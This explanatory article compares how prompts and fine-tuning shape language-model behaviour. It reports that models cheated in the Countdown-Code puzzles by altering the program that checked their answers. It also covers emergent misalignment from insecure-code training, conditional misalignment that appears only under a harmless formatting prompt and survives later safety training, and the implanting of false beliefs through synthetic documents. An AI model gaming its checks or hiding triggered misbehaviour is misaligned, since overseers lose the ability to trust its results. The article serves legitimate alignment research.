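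### Persona vectors

Prompts and training may also have similar effects when nobody has trained the model to imitate its prompted replies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as flattery or malice as directions in a model's activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to a reply. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait. The model answers questions under prompts that ask for the trait and under prompts that ask it to suppress the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

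v = mean activation (trait requested) − mean activation (trait suppressed).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also measure how far a training run has shifted the activations along v.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), vectors from these contrasting prompts predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The paper proposes that this happens because fine-tuning can act like a constant push along the vector, giving the model access to behaviour that its weights could already produce. If that is right, a system prompt and a training run can bring out the same character by similar means.

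Two other experiments support this view. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares a Llama model with versions fine-tuned to show particular personality traits, and concludes that fine-tuning mainly brought out features the model already had. On maths problems, the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models hardly differed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors from early stages of an OLMo model's pretraining and uses them to steer the finished assistant. The vectors still worked, so post-training seems to have adjusted how strongly the model expressed traits formed in pretraining.

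A shared direction is still weak evidence about how much behaviour will change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned with different proportions of harmful advice. In a Qwen model, internal readings moved steadily once 25% of the advice was harmful, but its answers after reasoning didn't change until the share reached 90%. Fine-tuning on correct advice also moved the readings, and that shift was larger than the extra shift from harmful advice. Someone who saw only the internal shift could therefore mistake harmless training for a change of character.

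### A weak prompt does not mean that training would fail

Prompts often move a model only part of the way towards a behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) describes 23 aspects of how AI agents carry out everyday tasks. When researchers told Gemma 4 12B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each aspect, the average rate of those behaviours rose from 3.3% to 21.5%. In the larger Gemma 4 31B, the rate rose from 3.6% to 23.0%, and the changes in the two models were strongly correlated across aspects (r = 0.91). A prompt's effect on one model can therefore be a good guide to its effect on a closely related model, but it doesn't show how far training could move either of them.

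Training sometimes produces behaviour that prompting doesn't. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour, such as bad medical advice, often failed to produce it in models that had not been fine-tuned, perhaps because the models refused. Fine-tuning on bad advice gets around such refusals by changing the weights that produce them. Even if a model resists a harmful prompt, a developer can't conclude that it would be safe to train on harmful data.

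### How far a change spreads

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes, did not have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that emergent misalignment has no standard rate, because the rate depends on the dataset, the model, the training setup and the judge.

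Text in the context window can have a similarly broad effect without changing the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, then asked 64 other questions on subjects from philosophy to quick money. They presented the same harmful answers either as the assistant's own replies or as documents to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports when the harmful answers appeared as its own replies rather than as documents.

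When the harmful advice came in documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, so reading it was not enough to cause the effect. Asking Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents raised the rate from 0% to 68%. On the 35 questions unrelated to money, risk or medicine, 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial replies, compared with 1.1% after the documents. Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with ten different sets of harmful answers per subject, and the rate was higher after the replies every time. If the difference were equally likely to go either way, all ten results would go in the same direction about once in 512 attempts.

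So broad effects are not unique to training. But the effect of these examples varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for finance, while several other current models had no gap. We also can't compare Gemini's rates with those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o, because the harmful material was different. A direct comparison would require putting the same examples in one model's prompt and, separately, in its training data.

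An observer could not have told from the content of Grok's posts in July 2025 whether the cause was a bad prompt or bad training, because Betley and colleagues had produced praise for Nazis, among other behaviours, by training on code.

Training can also produce a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, either without a system prompt or with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

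| Model and share of insecure code in training | No system prompt | Formatting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The formatting prompt contains only a rule about formatting and nothing hostile. If a company added it to a product built on one of these models, a before-and-after comparison would correctly show that the edit caused the bad answers. The instruction has this effect because it resembles the training data, so the effect reveals something about the weights that would not be visible without the prompt.

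Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The second round of training did not reliably remove the bad behavior. Models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained programming cues. A developer who tests a model only with its current system prompt may therefore approve one that misbehaves after a later prompt edit.

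### Drawing conclusions from a new fact

For new facts, a prompt can work much better than simple training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly always right when it had the whole dataset in its context window, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on the same data.

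The fine-tuned model's near-zero score is worse than guessing, since each question offered four names. The model always chose names it had learned to give as answers in training, even when they were wrong, so the score partly reflects how the dataset was built. The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller with invented words and simpler comparisons. When the facts were part of a larger system of knowledge, fine-tuning alone reversed some of them correctly.

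Better training data closed most of the gap between training on facts and reading them in context. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the dataset as context, had it write out rephrasings and inferences, and added these to the training set. In many tests, a model trained on the expanded set did as well as or better than one that read the facts in context. But neither method did well on categories about which the model had learned only a single fact.

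Anthropic sometimes adds the names of its newest models to older Claude prompts. If a prompt says that one model succeeded another, Claude can usually answer both "Which came first?" and "Which came second?" Training on that sentence alone might teach it to answer only one of those questions. So a prompt edit that adds a fact can make teaching that fact through training look easier than it is, unless the developer also writes varied training material.

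### Whether the change lasts

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared prompted and trained characters in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small open models eleven personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a malicious one. For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. They put the constitution in a larger model's system prompt, had that model answer questions in character, and trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. This is close to context distillation, except that the teacher is a different model.

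The researchers then had each trained model describe its own character and hold conversations with itself, and trained it further on 12,000 of these transcripts. To test the result, they sent 500 requests with added instructions to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier tried to identify the persona from each reply. Models given their character by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models stayed in character more reliably on average.

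The test somewhat favours training, because an order to ignore role-play contradicts a system prompt that assigns a role, whereas a trained model has no such prompt to ignore. This difference still matters to developers who want a character to survive manipulation by users. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, and large commercial models might maintain a prompted character better.

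Earlier turns in a conversation can also override a trained persona. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) measured how well the continuation matched the persona.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the prompted teacher | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
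| Imitation and self-description | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Models trained only to imitate the prompted teacher were easier to push out of character. So a system prompt's effect on a first reply doesn't determine how stable the corresponding trained character will be, because stability also depends on how the model is trained.

Prompts also lose influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds. They suggest that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates. Later experiments confirmed that models follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations. A test that starts a new chat for every question may therefore overstate the effect of a prompt edit in long conversations.

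The assistant manner that models learn in post-training can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three open models moved away from it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable when discussing code. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of its 23 frontier models during very long programming sessions. The results may differ because of session length, since one *ContextEcho* session had 9,643 steps. Compressing the session into a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but restating the instructions restored the assistant's manner.

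A software failure can remove the prompt that establishes a character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agent programs that lost the system prompt when a user resumed a session. The earlier conversation still showed the persona, but the model no longer had the instruction that established it. A character trained into the weights isn't lost this way, although a provider can switch models between sessions.

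### Whether the model defends a claim

A model may repeat a claim from its prompt and still abandon it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They said a model believes a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge.

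Researchers compared a persuasive system prompt with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, textbooks and other texts in which a given claim is true. For each claim, Claude wrote 20 candidate prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. The fine-tuning used 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

The two methods did similarly well on indirect tasks. Both led the model to use the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Training on documents avoids the weakness that Lampinen and colleagues found in simple fine-tuning, probably because the documents express a claim and its consequences in many ways. Slocum and colleagues found that this diversity was one of the main reasons the training generalised.

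The two models differed when the claim was challenged. The prompted model often gave up the claim when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it for four turns. The fine-tuned model usually kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Fine-tuning worked poorly only for claims that blatantly contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

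Tests of internal activity gave less clear results. Standard probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones, mostly classified the false claims as true under both methods. More demanding probes could classify nearly all of them as false, except for the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Researchers who relied only on standard probes and cooperative questions could have concluded that a prompt and training were interchangeable.

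In a newer experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to treat claims in its prompt as knowledge. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by the relevant claim in a special tag. They then put new claims in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt in 9% of replies. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%.

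The 9% is low largely because the original model, when it went along with the claim, nearly always mentioned where the claim came from. The model didn't necessarily ignore the prompt in the other 91% of replies. Even after the new training, the model gave up its claims under challenge more readily than models fine-tuned on a single claim. Still, the result shows that the difference between being told something and "knowing" it isn't fixed. Training can change how a model treats what it reads in a prompt, and can greatly increase the effect of the same text.

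Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on one false claim made models worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from fictional ones. A model trained to accept claims from its prompt kept most of this ability. Testing a claim in a prompt would therefore not warn a developer of this damage.

### When asking for a trait in training reduces it

In inoculation prompting, an instruction can have opposite effects depending on whether the model reads it in use or in training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

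Let D be the training data and W(D, P) the weights after training on D with prompt P attached. If f measures the share of replies in Spanish, then

f(W₀, P₁, C) > f(W₀, P₀, C),

but

f(W(D, P₁), P₀, C) < f(W(D, P₀), P₀, C).

A model uses more Spanish when the instruction is in its prompt. But a model trained with the instruction and then run without it uses less Spanish than one trained on the same data without the instruction. GPT-4.1 rarely answered English questions in Spanish to begin with, so the method prevents training from increasing its use of Spanish and doesn't reduce it below the original level.

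Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers likely, they cause little error, so training does less to make the model answer in Spanish generally. Capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Attaching "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code and two other datasets, though the models kept the narrow habits they had learned. The wording mattered, since a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code protected the model but a very similar prompt without that mention did not.

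The behavior a model shows during reinforcement learning can also depend on its prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes number puzzles in which models could cheat by changing the program that checked their answers. When the prompt included a hint about this loophole, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training. They almost stopped when researchers removed the hint. Someone who looked only at the training runs would have expected both models to keep cheating without it.

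Training a habit under one prompt doesn't always confine it to that prompt. OpenAI's models, for example, kept mentioning goblins without the "Nerdy" prompt. The experiments with insecure code suggest a possible reason. If the Nerdy prompt never mentioned creatures, goblins may have remained surprising enough for training to make mentioning them a general habit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

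If inoculation works by making a trait expected, prompts that bring out the trait more strongly should protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a 2025 study by Wichers and colleagues that found this pattern. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes an invented token that protected models even though it barely brought out the trait before training. On a Qwen model, an English description multiplied the odds of a reckless answer by at least 55, while the token multiplied them by about two to five. On Gemma, the token didn't bring out the trait at all. The strength of a prompt's immediate effect therefore doesn't reliably predict even how well the prompt inoculates.

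Inoculated models can also misbehave again when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although the prompt doesn't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues got similar results with harmless prompts, and even with prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt. Training on the model's own replies reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A company that inoculates its model and later edits the system prompt could trigger behaviour that its tests had missed.

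### Which conclusions carry over

The table assumes that the observer has already shown that only the prompt changed.

| Conclusion from a prompt edit | Does it carry over to training? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable of the behaviour | Yes | A developer can train the model to imitate its prompted replies |
| The edit has a certain effect on a set of questions | Yes, if the developer distils the prompt on similar questions | The training makes the two models match, with small losses |
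| The edit strengthens a trait | In part | Prompts and training can push along the same internal direction, but inoculation reverses the result |
| The effect stays within one subject, or spreads | In part | Both can spread, depending on the model, the examples and later cues |
| The model draws correct inferences from a new fact | In part | Simple fine-tuning can fail where varied documents succeed |
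| The behaviour fades or collapses under challenge | No | Training usually makes it more durable, though not permanent |
| The edit fails to produce the behaviour | No | Training can overcome refusals and weak obedience |
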